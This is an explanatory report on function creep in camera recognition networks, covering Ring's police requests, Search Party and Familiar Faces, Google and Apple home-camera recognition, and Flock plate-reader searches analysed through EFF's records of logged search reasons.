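# Function creep in camera recognition networks: how it happens and which controls have held

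## What function creep is and how camera recognition networks work

Function creep is the gradual, contestable expansion of a system beyond the purpose that originally justified it. Scholars use the term for identity numbers, DNA registers and medical databases. Cameras are especially prone to it because they record whatever passes in front of them, and people can choose later what to look for in the recording.

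A recognition network is a set of cameras, often with many different owners, whose images software can search for a target, which may be a particular animal, object, vehicle or person. Doorbell cameras become a recognition network when a single request can search a neighbourhood's devices, as with Search Party, the lost-dog feature of the doorbell company Ring. Plate readers, called ALPR in America and ANPR in Britain, form another kind of network, made up of roadside or car-mounted cameras that read number plates and store each with its time and place. A user is anyone who can start a search or obtain its results, including people who own no camera. A bystander is anyone recorded by a camera they don't own without having agreed to it.

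### What counts as creep

*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) applies the term to changes that imperceptibly transform the "proper activity" of a system that processes data, and are therefore contestable. It was the first paper about the concept itself, although hundreds of publications a year were already criticising function creep. In a hypothetical case, a town buys plate readers to find stolen cars. Two years later, an official adds the plates of people who owe parking fines to the list of wanted plates.

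The system's proper activity is finding stolen cars, because that is what the town understood it to be for. The hardware doesn't determine this purpose, since the readers photograph every plate both before and after the change. The change is transformative because a tool against thieves has become a tool for collecting debts from residents. It is imperceptible because it only adds a few rows to a list that already changes daily. It is contestable because people who agreed to the first use could reasonably have refused the second.

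Innovation, like function creep, changes what systems do. In a summary for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, Koops distinguishes them by whether people acknowledge the change. With function creep, people fail to recognise that the change is one of kind and needs discussion. Someone who calls a change function creep is therefore demanding a debate about it, but the label does not settle how that debate should end.

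Function creep can be imperceptible without being secret. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, contrasts small intrusions ("nicks") with large ones ("chops"). Each nick upsets fewer norms and gives the watcher less power, so it meets less resistance, and together the nicks get the public used to surveillance. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) restates Koops's idea as expansion "without an explicit decision", which is probably too strong for cameras. Somebody usually does decide to release the feature or sign the contract, but nobody describes that decision as a change of purpose.

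### Kornweitz's objection

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group, Kornweitz argues that widening use is the "modus operandi" of any algorithmic system, rather than a departure from normal operation as the account above assumes. Developers build face recognition and similar software so that people can put it to new uses. A system that controls workers' entry to a site can later log their attendance and then check for face masks. On this view, calling each step an aberration implies that someone had control over the system when nobody did, and it leaves unexamined who got to set the original purpose.

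Kornweitz describes a case that Koops's definition does not cover. When the World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis firm with ties to American intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to the United States. According to the programme, Palantir had no access to aid recipients' personal data. The workers were in more danger even though no data processing had changed. A camera scheme could do similar harm if people believe that its footage reaches an agency they fear.

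Some evidence suggests that manufacturers plan for new uses of their cameras. A 2016 study funded by the US Justice Department found that at least nine of 38 manufacturers of police body cameras included face recognition or were planning for its possible inclusion, according to *Law Enforcement's Pairing of Facial Recognition Technology with Body-Worn Cameras*. In *Purpose and Function Creep by Design*, Wisman (2013) suspected the European Union of similar planning in its policy on internet-connected devices. By contrast, Bøge and Lauritsen complain in *Reassembling surveillance creep* that too many studies still treat surveillance technology as spreading by its own inner logic. They point to work by Dahl and Sætnan, who trace creep to inventive users.

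These positions can be reconciled, because the product makes wider uses possible and a person still has to choose them. Kornweitz is right that anyone running a network should expect its uses to widen and prepare for it. But a change can be normal without anyone having agreed to it, and "function creep", as Koops uses it, is still the best term for that.

### Five ways a network widens

A network can start to recognise new targets. For example, the Brennan Center's *Automatic License Plate Readers* describes plate readers that also photograph a car's occupants and create a unique identifier for the vehicle.

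A camera network gains new users when people outside the original group can search its data. Some plate databases stay with one agency, according to NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers. Agencies pool others across a region, and private companies compile others from many sources and sell access by subscription. Drivers passing a camera cannot see which type of database it feeds.

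A new purpose can keep the same target and user, as with the parking fines, but more often it brings in new users. American prescription-monitoring databases began as tools for prescribers. State laws then gave police access, and in many places the databases are now used in criminal investigations, though "the data does not change," as *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* puts it.

The effect of keeping plate data longer is easy to underrate. A read, the stored record of one vehicle passing one plate reader, shows that a car was on a road. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out in *Automated License Plate Readers* that months of reads let police infer where the driver lives or works. A longer retention period, the time before reads are deleted, makes this possible with the same camera and search page.

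Duong (2024), a statistical analyst for the state of Colorado, notes that a plate reader records the plate, place, time and camera, but nothing that identifies the owner. Joining those records to the vehicle register attaches a name to every read.

Safeguards can also weaken while the official purpose stays the same. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi traces this through Swedish law in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). In 2008 Sweden let its signals-intelligence agency collect from fibre-optic cables but barred the police from directing the collection. In 2013 the police gained that power, on condition that they receive nothing about matters under criminal investigation. In 2019 Sweden replaced that condition with a weaker rule on how police could use the material. A camera network could change in a similar way, probably without news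 coverage, if its search form stopped requiring a case number.

### From image to search

A plate reader takes a picture with a high-speed camera that has an infrared filter, or with a pair of cameras. Software turns the plate's characters into text, and another program compares the text with a hot list of wanted plates. If it finds a match, called a hit, it alerts an operator. The IACP, the police chiefs' association, describes this sequence in its guide *Automated License Plate Recognition*. A dispatcher usually confirms that the plate is on the list before sending a patrol, though some systems send the hit straight to police vehicles, according to Police and Security News' *Fighting Crime with ALPRs* (2019).

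Agencies keep the plate reads of all vehicles, wanted or not, although a system could check each plate against a hot list and immediately discard those that don't match. NACDL notes that entries can number in the billions. Keeping these reads makes it possible to search them after an incident. *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works*, by the manufacturer Flock Safety, lists searches by plate, partial plate, vehicle description, time window or location. A search by place and time covers every car recorded there, including those that were not on a hot list.

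Face recognition follows the same order with a different link in the middle. Software detects a face, checks that the image is good enough, and converts it into a face template, a set of numbers that looks nothing like the face. Engineers elsewhere in AI call the same thing an embedding, as Paravision's *Introduction to Face Recognition* explains. *Face Recognition* (2006), a US government primer, sets out an older way of getting the numbers: treat each face as a weighted sum of standard component images, called eigenfaces, and keep only the weights. To compare two faces, the software measures the distance between their templates. If the numbers are a₁ … aₙ for one face and b₁ … bₙ for the other, a common measure is

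d = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²]

and any pair with d below a chosen threshold counts as a possible match. A looser threshold catches more true matches and also more strangers. Current systems get their numbers from neural networks, but they still compare templates by closeness.

Face recognition software must compute a template from a passer-by's face before it can check whether that person is the one being sought. ROC's *Face Recognition Dictionary* (2018) defines enrolment as detecting every face in a frame and producing a template for each. Bystanders therefore get templates too, even when the search is for someone else.

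Now take a simple dog finder. An owner uploads a photograph, software looks for similar dogs in recent clips from nearby cameras, and the network alerts the owner of a camera that has a likely match. Turning it into a person finder would involve these changes:

| Link | Dog finder | Person finder | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, power, connection | On the porch | On the porch | Nothing |
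| Detection | Finds dogs | Finds faces | Software |
| Template | Numbers that tell dogs apart | Numbers that tell faces apart | Software |
| Reference image | Photograph of the dog | Photograph of the person | Input |
| Match | Distance and threshold | Distance and threshold | The threshold |
| Storage | Recent clips | The same clips | Nothing |
| Search and alert | Request to nearby cameras | Request to nearby cameras | The wording |

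The only changes needed are to software or data, and a company can often make them remotely. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* notes that analytics software can be added to any digital video system, including private home cameras. A good face recognition model takes substantial engineering, but firms such as Paravision and ROC specialise in this work, so a camera maker doesn't have to start from scratch.

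How far back a network can search for a new target depends on what it stores. If it keeps video clips, a face detector can run over last month's footage. If it deletes the video and keeps only the dog templates, the detector has no past footage to search.

### Old footage, new software

Software has been turning ordinary cameras into plate readers for some time. In 2019, Police and Security News reported that it could do this with existing CCTV, and that a suitable camera could cost as little as $150, whereas plate-reader cameras had once cost $10,000 or more. The obstacle was the viewing angle, because plate-recognition software is designed to read plates within about 30 degrees of head-on, a view that cash-machine cameras and dashcams seldom provide.

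*Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing* (Adamenko, Ben Aharon and colleagues, 2026) measured how far restoration software can push past this limit. The researchers generated images of six-digit plates and turned them by up to 89 degrees sideways, vertically or both. They blurred and compressed the images, straightened them, restored them with one of five networks, and ran a standard text reader on the results. A combination of angles counted as recoverable if the system read at least 90% of the plates shown at those angles. About 90 to 92% of combinations were recoverable. Recovery broke down where both angles exceeded roughly 80 degrees. Turning a plate sideways did more harm than tilting it vertically, because a sideways turn squeezes the digits together.

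The researchers also used photographs of real plates, which they warped by computer to steep angles. Past 45 degrees, restoration raised the share of plates that the software read in full from 42.5% to 80.8% in a Chinese dataset, and from 66.0% to 96.5% for plates in the South American Mercosur format. Restoration worked over a much narrower range of angles than in the synthetic test: on the Chinese plates, the recoverable region grew from 44.5% to 60% of the angle grid. None of the original photographs showed a plate at more than 60 degrees, so the steepest results still need to be tested on street cameras.

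Some of the restorers were generative networks, which learn to produce convincing images, and these at times returned a sharp plate with the wrong digits. One of them lowered the share of older Brazilian plates read correctly from 63.2% to 53.6%. Operators know to distrust a blurred plate, but a sharp one with the wrong digits can send the police to somebody else's car.

Even with those limits, a software update may make it possible to read a plate that was illegible when recorded, without a new camera or a new rule. Naarttijärvi distinguishes this growth in depth from growth in scope, and legislators are prone to miss it. Swedish legislators reused the same assessment of telephone metadata for decades, while the data came to show where people were from minute to minute. Adamenko and colleagues suggest that their method might also work on faces and gait. They also note that cities can reuse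 such sensors "at near-zero marginal cost", which matters at least as much as the angles.

### Why the second use comes cheap

Better software makes a second use of a camera network possible, and its low cost leads people to adopt it. Volokh's 2003 *Harvard Law Review* article, *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, describes several ways one decision can make a later one more likely. In the one that fits cameras best, money spent on the first decision also pays for things the second one needs. This can happen without anyone following a precedent or changing their mind.

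Volokh gives the example of a plan to put video cameras on street lamps. In it, 20% of voters oppose the cameras outright, 20% want them without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60% want them with both. If 30% of each of the last two groups vote no because of the expense, plain cameras pass with 14% + 42% = 56% of the vote. A few years later, the cameras are installed and paid for, and face recognition passes with 60%. Only 42% of the same voters would have backed the full package at the outset. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have therefore helped bring in the face recognition they opposed.

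The same thing happens in budgets. In an invented example, a town pays $300,000 a year for a hundred plate readers and values the stolen cars they recover at $350,000. An official then proposes searching the stored reads to trace people who dump rubbish by the road, which would save $40,000 in clean-up and cost $15,000 in software and staff time. As a separate project, it would also have to cover the cameras, so the town would spend $315,000 to save $40,000. Because the town already has the cameras, it compares the $40,000 saving with only the $15,000 in added costs and approves the proposal.

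If F is the yearly cost of the network, c the added cost of a new use and v the value of that use, then before installation the use is worth doing only if v > F + c. Once the cameras are installed, v only has to exceed c. In this town, any use with an added cost of $15,000 and a value between $15,000 and $315,000 is worth doing only because the cameras are already there. If tracing dumpers also puts innocent drivers under suspicion, a harm worth $60,000 a year to them, the town as a whole is $35,000 worse off, even though its accounts show a gain of $25,000.

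Money is only one obstacle to expanding a system. *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power a first step would give the government, and what each would make easier next. For instance, a pilot that runs without scandal removes the fear that a larger scheme would go badly.

It is hard to know how often this happens in practice. Volokh concedes that it is generally very hard to tell whether a first decision caused a second or whether the second would have come anyway, and his street lamp example is hypothetical. An earlier law can also lead to a broader one by serving as a precedent. A Swedish act of 1973 allowed preventive surveillance of suspected foreign terrorists whom the state could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. When the government extended preventive surveillance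 much more widely in 2007, it cited the old act as evidence that the new powers were not unusual.

In Volokh's model, a constitutional bar can block the second step, and so can equipment that makes the step expensive, such as cameras that do not work with face recognition. The equipment barrier looks weaker now that software can make up for a badly placed camera. A firm legal bar also lets people who want only the first use vote for it without fearing that it will lead to the second. Some face-recognition systems around 2001 followed a rule of "no match, no memory" and immediately discarded every face that failed to match.

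### When widening is legitimate

Some new uses are good. Kornweitz cites researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer who used a medical risk-scoring system for a purpose it was not built for. They compared its scores by patients' race and found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Few residents would object if license plate readers bought to find stolen cars also helped find an abducted child. Expanding a system's use is legitimate when the people responsible decide on it openly, the law allows it, and the people it affects want it.

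Deciding openly requires acknowledging that something is changing. Sweden passed its surveillance laws through the ordinary legislative process, but a government that describes its new powers as nothing unusual leaves little to debate. According to Kornweitz, Koops proposes reviewing the system regularly and, where it has crept, having those in charge either argue that the new activity fits the system's purpose or make the activity more acceptable.

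Legality is a limited test of new uses of personal data. European data-protection law forbids processing such data in ways incompatible with the purpose of collection, but Kornweitz observes that the meaning of "incompatible" is often unclear and that police and intelligence agencies can override the rule on national security grounds.

Finding out what the affected people want is harder still, because most of them are bystanders. The owner of a doorbell camera can agree to a dog search, but nobody asks the neighbour who walks past it every morning. Councils face the same problem on a larger scale. EFF found that Tiburon, a Californian town of just over 9,000 people, had put plate readers at its entrances and exits, so that nobody could visit without leaving a record. People who drive in to work or to see friends cannot vote on what happens to those records, as residents can.

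## How home camera networks gained new targets and users

A Ring doorbell lets its owner see on a phone who is at the door. Since 2019, Ring has expanded a system for police to request recordings from owners, closed it, and opened another. It has also added software to detect dogs, smoke and faces, and it now lets people without a camera start a search of their neighbours' cameras.

Whether this is function creep depends partly on whose purpose you start from. When Amazon bought Ring for $839 million in 2018, the founder, Jamie Siminoff, spoke of "our mission to reduce crime in neighborhoods", according to Engadget's *Ring could be planning to expand Search Party feature beyond dogs*. By that standard, a police request for footage fits the product's original purpose. Someone who bought the doorbell to avoid missing parcels would see the police as a new user with a new purpose. Koops's test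 is what people understood the system to be for, and the seller and many of its buyers probably understood that differently.

### Police requests, 2019 to 2024

Ring's Neighbors app is a local message board where people post about crimes, lost pets and other events. Public agencies reach it through the separate Neighbors Public Safety Service, which for several years let police ask camera owners for recordings. Ring had partnerships with over 400 police departments in 2019, according to the office of Senator Edward Markey (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat who has questioned Amazon about Ring since that year. By July 2022 the service had 2,161 law enforcement agencies, more than five times as many as in November 2019, Markey's office (2022) reported. It also had 455 fire departments, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon defends Ring data sharing practices to US Senator*.

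The programme gave the cameras new users and a new purpose, since a recording of one household's porch could now serve as evidence in a case unrelated to that household. Ring put few conditions on how agencies handled the footage. According to Markey's (2025) letter to Amazon's chief executive, the company disclosed in 2019 that it set no security requirements for agencies that received footage, did not limit how long they kept it or restrict them from sharing it, and required no standard of evidence for requests.

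At first, police could email camera owners directly to request video. In 2021, the year of a civil rights audit by New York University's Policing Project, Ring replaced the emails with public posts in Neighbors. EFF attributes the change to public outcry and pressure from campaigners. Unlike the emails, the posts let residents and reporters read their police department's requests and count them. Ring also reworded its consent prompt to make clearer that owners could refuse, and it stopped forwarding users' incident posts to the police on its own initiative.

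These reforms changed how police asked but did little to limit who could ask, and the number of agencies kept rising. In January 2024, Ring closed the request tool. EFF welcomed this as a victory but warned that officers could still knock on doors and ask for footage. They could also get it from Ring through legal orders or in emergencies. By July 2022, Ring had handed over video 11 times that year in response to emergency requests, which did not require the owner's consent.

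### Requests return through Axon

The closure lasted less than two years. In 2025 Ring brought police requests back as Community Requests, in partnership with Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. An agency investigating an incident can ask for video from a particular area. Police1 reports that the agency must submit its request through an outside evidence-management platform. According to Ring (2026), every request is public and searchable, and owners can share video or ignore the request. Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now* explains that owners can also hide all requests in the app's feed settings.

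The new tool therefore keeps the public posting that Ring adopted in 2021. But Justin Brookman, who directs technology policy at Consumer Reports, warns that owners who share a video lose control over how long police keep it and how they use it. Markey raised the same problem in 2019.

Community Requests can help solve serious crimes. After a shooting near Brown University in December 2025, the police in Providence, Rhode Island, posted a request, and within hours seven neighbours had shared 168 videos. Ring credits one of these with revealing a new witness, who helped police identify the suspect's vehicle. Companies naturally publicise their best cases, but this one comes close to a legitimate second use. The police asked openly, for a purpose most residents would support, and the camera owners agreed, although passers-by in the videos had no say in whether they were shared.

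In 2022, only police and fire departments had joined Ring's Public Safety Service. In November 2025, Ring (2025) told Markey that the service's users included 2,723 police departments, 626 fire departments, 43 animal services, 27 agencies dealing with homelessness, addiction, mental health and related needs, and 157 others, among them neighbourhood associations and theatre groups.

The figure of 2,723 is the number of departments on a messaging service, not the number that receive doorbell footage. A department that posts flood warnings and never asks for a video is counted the same as one that collects 168 videos in a single case. The figure also doesn't show how many departments can send a Community Request, because that requires the evidence platform as well.

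The number of police agencies on the service rose by about a quarter between 2022 and 2025, although Ring offered them no request tool for much of that time. (The earlier figure was for "law enforcement agencies", so the two may not cover exactly the same bodies.) This rise suggests that the number of agencies is a poor measure of how much footage police obtain. To measure that, a councillor would need the number of requests, the number of videos that owners shared in reply, and the number that Ring itself disclosed.

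### How Search Party works

Police requests depend on people looking through their own recordings. In October 2025 Ring launched Search Party, in which software does the looking, and its doorbells became a recognition network. Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party* and an announcement by Amazon describe the sequence:

1. Someone posts a photograph of a lost dog in the Ring app and starts a Search Party.
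2. Software checks the recordings of nearby outdoor Ring cameras for dogs that resemble it.
3. If it finds a likely match, the camera's owner gets an alert with the photograph and the footage.
4. The owner can ignore the alert or respond to it. One tap sends the footage and its location, Ring explains, or the owner can call the neighbour instead.
5. The search ends after a few hours unless the person who started it confirms that the dog is still missing.

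Ring camera owners have much less say over searching than over sharing. Ring tells customers that "nothing is shared automatically," which is accurate, but Search Party is on by default, and Consumer Reports notes that it scans the available cameras in a neighbourhood without asking permission each time.

Suppose Search Party searches the recordings of 200 cameras for a dog and finds a similar one on three of them. One of those three owners then sends a clip. The other 197 owners made no decision about this search, even though the software searched their recordings too. Owners who object can turn Search Party off for all or some of their cameras, if they know the setting exists.

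### From dogs to wildfires, and from owners to everyone

By December 2025 Ring's instructions for Search Party also covered wildfires. This part, called Fire Watch, relies on Watch Duty, a non-profit that monitors fires. When Watch Duty reports a fire nearby, Ring notifies owners, and software on eligible outdoor cameras starts looking for flames and smoke. Smoke and flame detection is available only to subscribers and is on by default. Ring warns that it can miss fires and raise false alarms.

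Fire Watch added a target that few people would object to, but it also added new recipients and a broader kind of consent. An owner whose camera spots a dog decides whether to share one clip, whereas an owner who agrees to help with a fire sends Watch Duty still images for up to 24 hours, each with the camera's location and the time. Ring sends a reminder after 23 hours, and sharing stops unless the owner extends it. Watch Duty may put the images on a public map, and Ring acknowledges that images already made public may be beyond its control.

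The time limit and the need to agree again for each fire are sensible safeguards, but a camera pointed at a hillside may also capture residents leaving on the road below with their children and belongings.

On 5 February 2026, FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon's Ring expands AI-powered network to help locate lost dogs* reported that anyone in the United States with the Ring app could now start a Search Party, even without owning a Ring device. The feature still searched for lost dogs, but its potential users were no longer limited to Ring's customers. Amazon also promised $1 million to equip animal shelters with Ring cameras and aimed to reach more than 4,000 shelters.

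A search for a missing dog could also be used to find its owner. Someone trying to find a former partner could report that person's dog as missing and wait for a neighbour to send a clip and a location. This misuse is hypothetical, and it would work only if a camera owner agreed to share. But the camera owner sees only a photograph of a dog and a request for help, and cannot easily tell whether the story is true.

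Amazon credits Search Party with reuniting more than one lost dog a day with its family. In Wichita, Kansas, the owner of a dog called Nyx had only a neighbour's clip to go on, and she found him within 15 minutes. The scale of the benefit is hard to judge because Amazon gave no figures for how many searches people had started or how many cameras the software had checked. Users of Neighbors posted more than a million reports of lost or found pets in a year. At one reunion a day, Search Party would reunite one dog for about every 2,700 reports. That comparison is harsh, because the feature was only a few months old and covered only dogs, but it suggests that the software searches a great many recordings for each dog it finds.

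### Familiar Faces

In 2019, Senator Markey asked whether Ring planned to put face recognition in its doorbells. Amazon, which owns Ring, declined to answer and later refused to rule the technology out. In autumn 2025, Ring announced Familiar Faces, a feature that recognises people, to begin rolling out in the United States and Canada that December.

Ring's face recognition feature is opt-in. Owners who turn it on can name the people who appear on camera, and the app then sends alerts such as "Emma at Front Door" instead of a general notice that it has detected a person. Ring presents this as a way to reduce needless notifications. It stores the reference data for a named face until the owner deletes it, and removes the data for an unnamed face after 30 days.

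Only the owner opts in, but the feature can also store a face template for other people, such as a courier or a neighbour's child. Markey mainly objects that these people get no notice or choice.

Ring answered that it reminds owners to obey any law that requires consent, and that people who want a recording deleted should contact the camera's owner. This can work for a friend who visits often, but a courier who delivers to a hundred houses a day would have to find out which ones had Familiar Faces turned on, then ask each owner separately.

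Ring was more definite about some forms of police access than others. It told Markey that it does not share biometric data through the Public Safety Service and has no mechanism for giving police live views. When he asked whether it shares biometric data with law enforcement at all, including the Department of Homeland Security, it referred him to its published guidelines. Ring also said that it tests the software for differences in accuracy between demographic groups but does not publish detailed results, so outsiders cannot check how often the software mistakes a stranger for someone the user knows.

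### The Flock partnership and the Super Bowl advertisement

In October 2025, the month of Search Party's launch, Ring and the plate-reader company Flock Safety announced that they would connect their systems. Police using Flock's FlockOS or Nova software would have been able to send Community Requests for doorbell video. Engadget's *Ring calls off partnership with police surveillance provider Flock Safety* reports that they would have had to specify the place and time of the incident. Ring owners would still have decided whether to share. The partnership would have changed the number and kind of users by giving agencies that already worked in Flock's software a second way to request doorbell video, alongside Axon's.

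On 8 February 2026, Ring aired a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party in which a network of cameras found a lost dog. Many viewers saw the network as a surveillance system. Four days later, Ring and Flock cancelled their planned Community Requests integration. Ring said the integration would have taken "significantly more time and resources than anticipated", while Flock Safety's *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026) presented the decision as the best way for each company to serve its own customers. Both companies said the integration had never launched and that Flock had received no videos from Ring's customers.

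Markey credited the public backlash with ending the deal between Ring and Flock. The timing makes that plausible, but neither company cited the backlash as a reason. Fortune (2026) also pointed out that Search Party, the feature Ring had advertised, had nothing to do with Flock.

Protest may have ended the deal, but nobody had yet used the part of the system it covered. Community Requests continued through Axon, and Ring kept Search Party, the feature the advertisement had shown.

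### The leaked email and Ring's reply

Later that February, 404 Media published part of a message Siminoff had sent to all Ring staff in October 2025, in *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand 'Search Party' Surveillance Beyond Dogs*. He wrote that the foundation built with Search Party, "first for finding dogs", would become one of the company's most important technologies, and that he could now see a future in which Ring would "zero out crime in neighborhoods". 404 Media took this to mean that Ring never intended to limit the feature to dogs.

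Ring disputed that reading, according to TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'*. A spokesperson said that Siminoff had been speaking broadly about what several customer-controlled features might achieve together over the long term, and that no single feature was meant to eliminate crime. The spokesperson added that Search Party's detection was built specifically for dogs and "does not process human biometrics or track people". Customers still decide whether to share a video. Siminoff writes such emails knowing that they may leak.

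The email is weaker evidence than the headlines implied. It does not mention a person-finding feature or set a date, and Engadget cautioned that an email does not necessarily amount to a company plan. In its reply, Ring described what Search Party does now but made no promise about what it will do later.

Both accounts can be true. Search Party's dog software cannot pick out a person, but Siminoff called what Ring had made a "foundation", and most of a dog finder can be reused in a person finder.

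### What Ring's cameras look for now

In July 2026, Ring's help pages listed two targets for Search Party, dogs and wildfires. By December 2026, no extension to people, cats or any other animal was publicly known. However, the setting that controls the dog search has a broader name, "Search for Lost Pets". If Ring added cats, owners who had left that setting on might have their cameras included without making a new choice.

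Critics predict that Ring will combine features that already exist separately. An Engadget writer suggested that pairing the reach of Search Party with the face recognition in Familiar Faces would create a powerful tool for finding specific people. Comparing the two features shows what Ring would have to change to build it.

| Feature | What it looks for | Whose cameras | Who starts it | Default |
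|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search Party for dogs | A reported dog | Nearby outdoor Ring cameras | Anyone in the US with the app | On |
| Fire Watch | Flames and smoke | Subscribers' outdoor cameras near a fire | Ring, after a Watch Duty report | On |
| Familiar Faces | Faces | The owner's own | The owner | Off |
| Community Requests | Nothing automatically; owners choose the clips | Cameras in an area the police choose | Police | Requests visible; sharing optional |

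A neighbourhood search for a person would combine the face recognition in Ring's Familiar Faces with the multi-household camera search in its Search Party. Because Ring has both parts, it is worth watching for changes such as a face search that covers more than one household, or software that answers a police request by finding the clips itself. Neither is known to have happened.

Markey's warning about immigration enforcement is also a prediction. He wrote that it was "not hard to imagine" officials seeking Ring's face data to find people for deportation, and he pointed to reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement was already adopting face recognition. Those reports establish a motive, but he cited no case in which the agency had obtained such data from Ring.

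In August 2026, Ring introduced Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE), which should reduce the company's own access to recordings and is to become the default for users worldwide (Wilmot, *Ring is changing how it protects your security camera footage*, 2026).

### Google: recognition without a face

Ring was late to adopt face recognition. Google offered it on its Nest cameras in 2017, according to T3's *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense*. Because other companies already offered the technology, by 2025 Ring could defend Familiar Faces to Markey by calling it a common feature that customers expect.

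Google's version prompts the owner about each unfamiliar face and saves the answers in a library shared by all the Nest cameras in the home. Household members can see the library, except children under 13 in the United States. In June 2026 Google announced that the software would also use clothing and body size when no face is visible. By August, Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* listed both signals as part of how the feature works.

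The change looked like a fix to an existing feature. A 9to5Google writer who uses a Nest camera every day complained that familiar face detection "just doesn't work very well" and hoped the additional signals would improve it. The signals should give owners fewer wrong or missing names, but they may also let the camera recognize passers-by who turn away or pull up a hood. This is growth in depth in Naarttijärvi's sense, and it is hard to notice because companies don't announce accuracy improvements as new forms of surveillance.

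Clothing such as a red coat may identify someone for only an afternoon, whereas a face template can last for years. The library also covers only one home, so recognising a neighbour on one household's camera does not start a search on the camera next door. Google's newer cameras store face, clothing and body data on the device, but its older models and the onn cameras sold by Walmart keep familiar-face data in the cloud.

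### Apple: more recognition, closed to the company

Since 2019, Apple's HomeKit Secure Video service has stored footage from other manufacturers' cameras, encrypted so that Apple cannot view it. The service can also recognise people whom the owner has tagged in a personal photo library, as Logitech explained when it introduced a compatible doorbell. Owners had tagged friends and relatives to organise their albums, and the same tags could now be used to identify them at the door.

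iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's operating system, adds written descriptions of videos and a search function for clips, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 hints at all-new Home product launching soon*. MacRumors' *Apple Planning AI Home Security Camera and Service for 2027* (2026) reports that the Home app can also group footage from different cameras. Owners can now search recordings they once had to scroll through, even if they bought their cameras years ago.

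In October 2026 Apple announced a doorbell and cameras that it had designed with the electronics company LG. Information Age's *Apple unveils HomeView smart hub and home security devices* (2026) reported that they would launch in the United States, Canada and Britain in December. According to McNeal's *Apple targets Google Nest in major smart home expansion* (2026), a few other products in the range will follow in early 2027. Bloomberg expects a separate, Apple-branded security camera in 2027. Apple's new home-control display, HomeView, can recognise up to six people and show each of them their own messages and calendar. It can also serve as a security camera, according to AppleInsider's *HomeView can behave like a HomeKit security camera* (2026), so a household that buys it to control the lights also gets another camera.

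Apple has added search and recognition features, much as its competitors have, but it has kept the group of users small. It promises end-to-end encryption for the whole range, so that only owners and the people they choose can see the data. The technology writer John Gruber, whom Tsai (2026) quotes in *Apple Home Collection*, doubts the choice of LG as a partner because the company had just been accused of spying on customers through its televisions, which it has denied.

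### Ring Neighbours in Britain

Ring brought its message board to Britain as Ring Neighbours on 16 September 2026. The app is free and open to people who don't own a Ring device, according to *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates* (Wilmot, 2026). A month later Fraser Sampson, a former Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, wrote in *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network* (2026) that community watch groups could become extensions of police surveillance.

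Ring Neighbours launched in Britain as a place for residents to post alerts, not as a biometric network. In July, before the launch, Ring still listed Search Party as available only in the United States. But the American service also began with neighbours posting messages. Police requests followed, and automated searches came years later, at first for lost dogs. A council that wants a say in how Ring Neighbours develops would do well to ask now whether police forces will be able to request video through it, and whether Ring will ask camera owners before it turns on any new search.

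## How plate-reader networks gained new uses

Doorbell cameras mostly gained new uses through new features. Plate-reader networks could gain them without new features, because once police could search stored plate reads, an officer could use the same search page for a new purpose by typing a different reason.

The engineer Garrett Langley founded Flock Safety after a string of break-ins in metropolitan Atlanta led him to ask why local police had so little evidence (Gioino, *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*, 2026). The company marketed its cameras mainly to small towns, as a way to stop carjackings and find missing people (404 Media, *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*). By August 2026 it had more than 120,000 cameras (Axios, *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). They make about 20 billion reads a month (Reason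 Foundation, *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*), or roughly 5,500 per camera per day.

### What officers typed in the search box

When an officer starts a search, Flock's software prompts for a reason and saves it in an audit log, along with who searched, when and for what. Many searches are network searches, which query the plate readers of many agencies at once. These appear in the logs of the agencies that own the cameras, so a public-records request to one police department can reveal searches by departments all over the country.

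EFF used public records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million plate-reader searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It counted a search as protest-related if the reason logged for it included a protest or a related term. Some entries named the event, while others listed only "protest" but coincided with a known demonstration. By this count, more than 50 agencies together ran hundreds of protest-related searches, including at least 38 by police in Tulsa, Oklahoma.

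The entries cover very different conduct. During the No Kings marches against the Trump administration in June 2025, police in Tempe, Arizona, cited a march as the reason for a search that seems to have covered any red vehicle seen in a certain period rather than a particular plate. An officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches after a tip about someone causing harm during protests. Those searches may well have protected the marchers. Border Patrol ran seven searches for a driver who had raised his middle finger at vehicles carrying detainees and then allegedly forced one to brake hard. It gave assault on an agent as the reason, and the driver later faced a federal charge.

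In a separate analysis covering June 2024 to October 2025, EFF found that more than 80 agencies had run hundreds of searches with "roma" or a slur for Romani people in the reason field, often without mentioning a crime. EFF generally excluded the word "Romanian" from its count, along with one agency that explained its search term was somebody's name. Another 400 searches used terms for Travellers, particularly Irish Travellers.

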